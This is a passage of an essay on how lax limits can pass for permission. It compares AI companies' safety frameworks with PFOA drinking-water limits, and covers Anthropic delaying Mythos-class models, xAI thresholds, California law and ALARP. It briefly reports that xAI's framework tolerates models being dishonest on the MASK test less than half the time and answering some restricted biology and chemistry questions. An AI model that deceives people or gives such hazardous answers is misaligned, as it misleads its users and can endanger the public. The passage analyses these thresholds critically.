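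Amodei responds, in a statement that Zvi reproduces, by pointing to what Anthropic has given up for safety. He says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Since Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covered cyber attacks, by this account the company was more cautious than the policy required. That counts in its favour, but without a commitment, outsiders have little basis for expecting the same caution next time.

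### Limits that look like permission

A utility with 60 parts per trillion of PFOA in its water in 2021 could truthfully tell customers that the water met EPA's advice. In 2022, EPA lowered the advised level, and the same water then had 15,000 times that level. The utility had done nothing wrong, but customers who remembered the earlier assurance had a reason to doubt the next one.

The legal limit could cause the same problem. A utility at 3.9 parts per trillion complies with the limit of 4, although EPA says risk keeps falling as the concentration does. The proposed extension would add a second number that utilities might treat as good enough. A utility already at 11 parts per trillion would be below the 12 that triggers the extra condition, so if it met EPA's other criteria, it could have until 2031 to reach 4. EPA says utilities must apply for the extension, so it is at least not automatic.

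Companies' own commitments can be lax in a similar way. xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusually easy to check because it uses numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, it requires the company's models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The institute adds that xAI did not link these thresholds to particular threats or safeguards. People who learn what the thresholds permit may be unimpressed that a company meets them.

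Law could make an undemanding level look more trustworthy than it is. Since California lets developers choose most of their own levels, a company that says it complies with state law may only have kept an easy promise. The public would have to read the company's framework to find out.

A lax limit can still be worth having, because a stricter one that most companies ignored would not earn much trust either. Britain's duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) at least stops nuclear operators from treating a limit as permission to go right up to it. AI companies could take the simpler step of publishing how close each model came to a level, as well as whether it crossed it. Google already does some of this when it reports that a model has reached an alert threshold but not the critical level above it.

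It is too early to say whether binding rules will earn AI companies more trust than voluntary ones. Wang and colleagues note that both kinds of policy are so recent that there is little evidence on how well either works. If binding rules were enforced without outside verification, the public would still have to rely on the companies' own accounts of whether they had obeyed the law.
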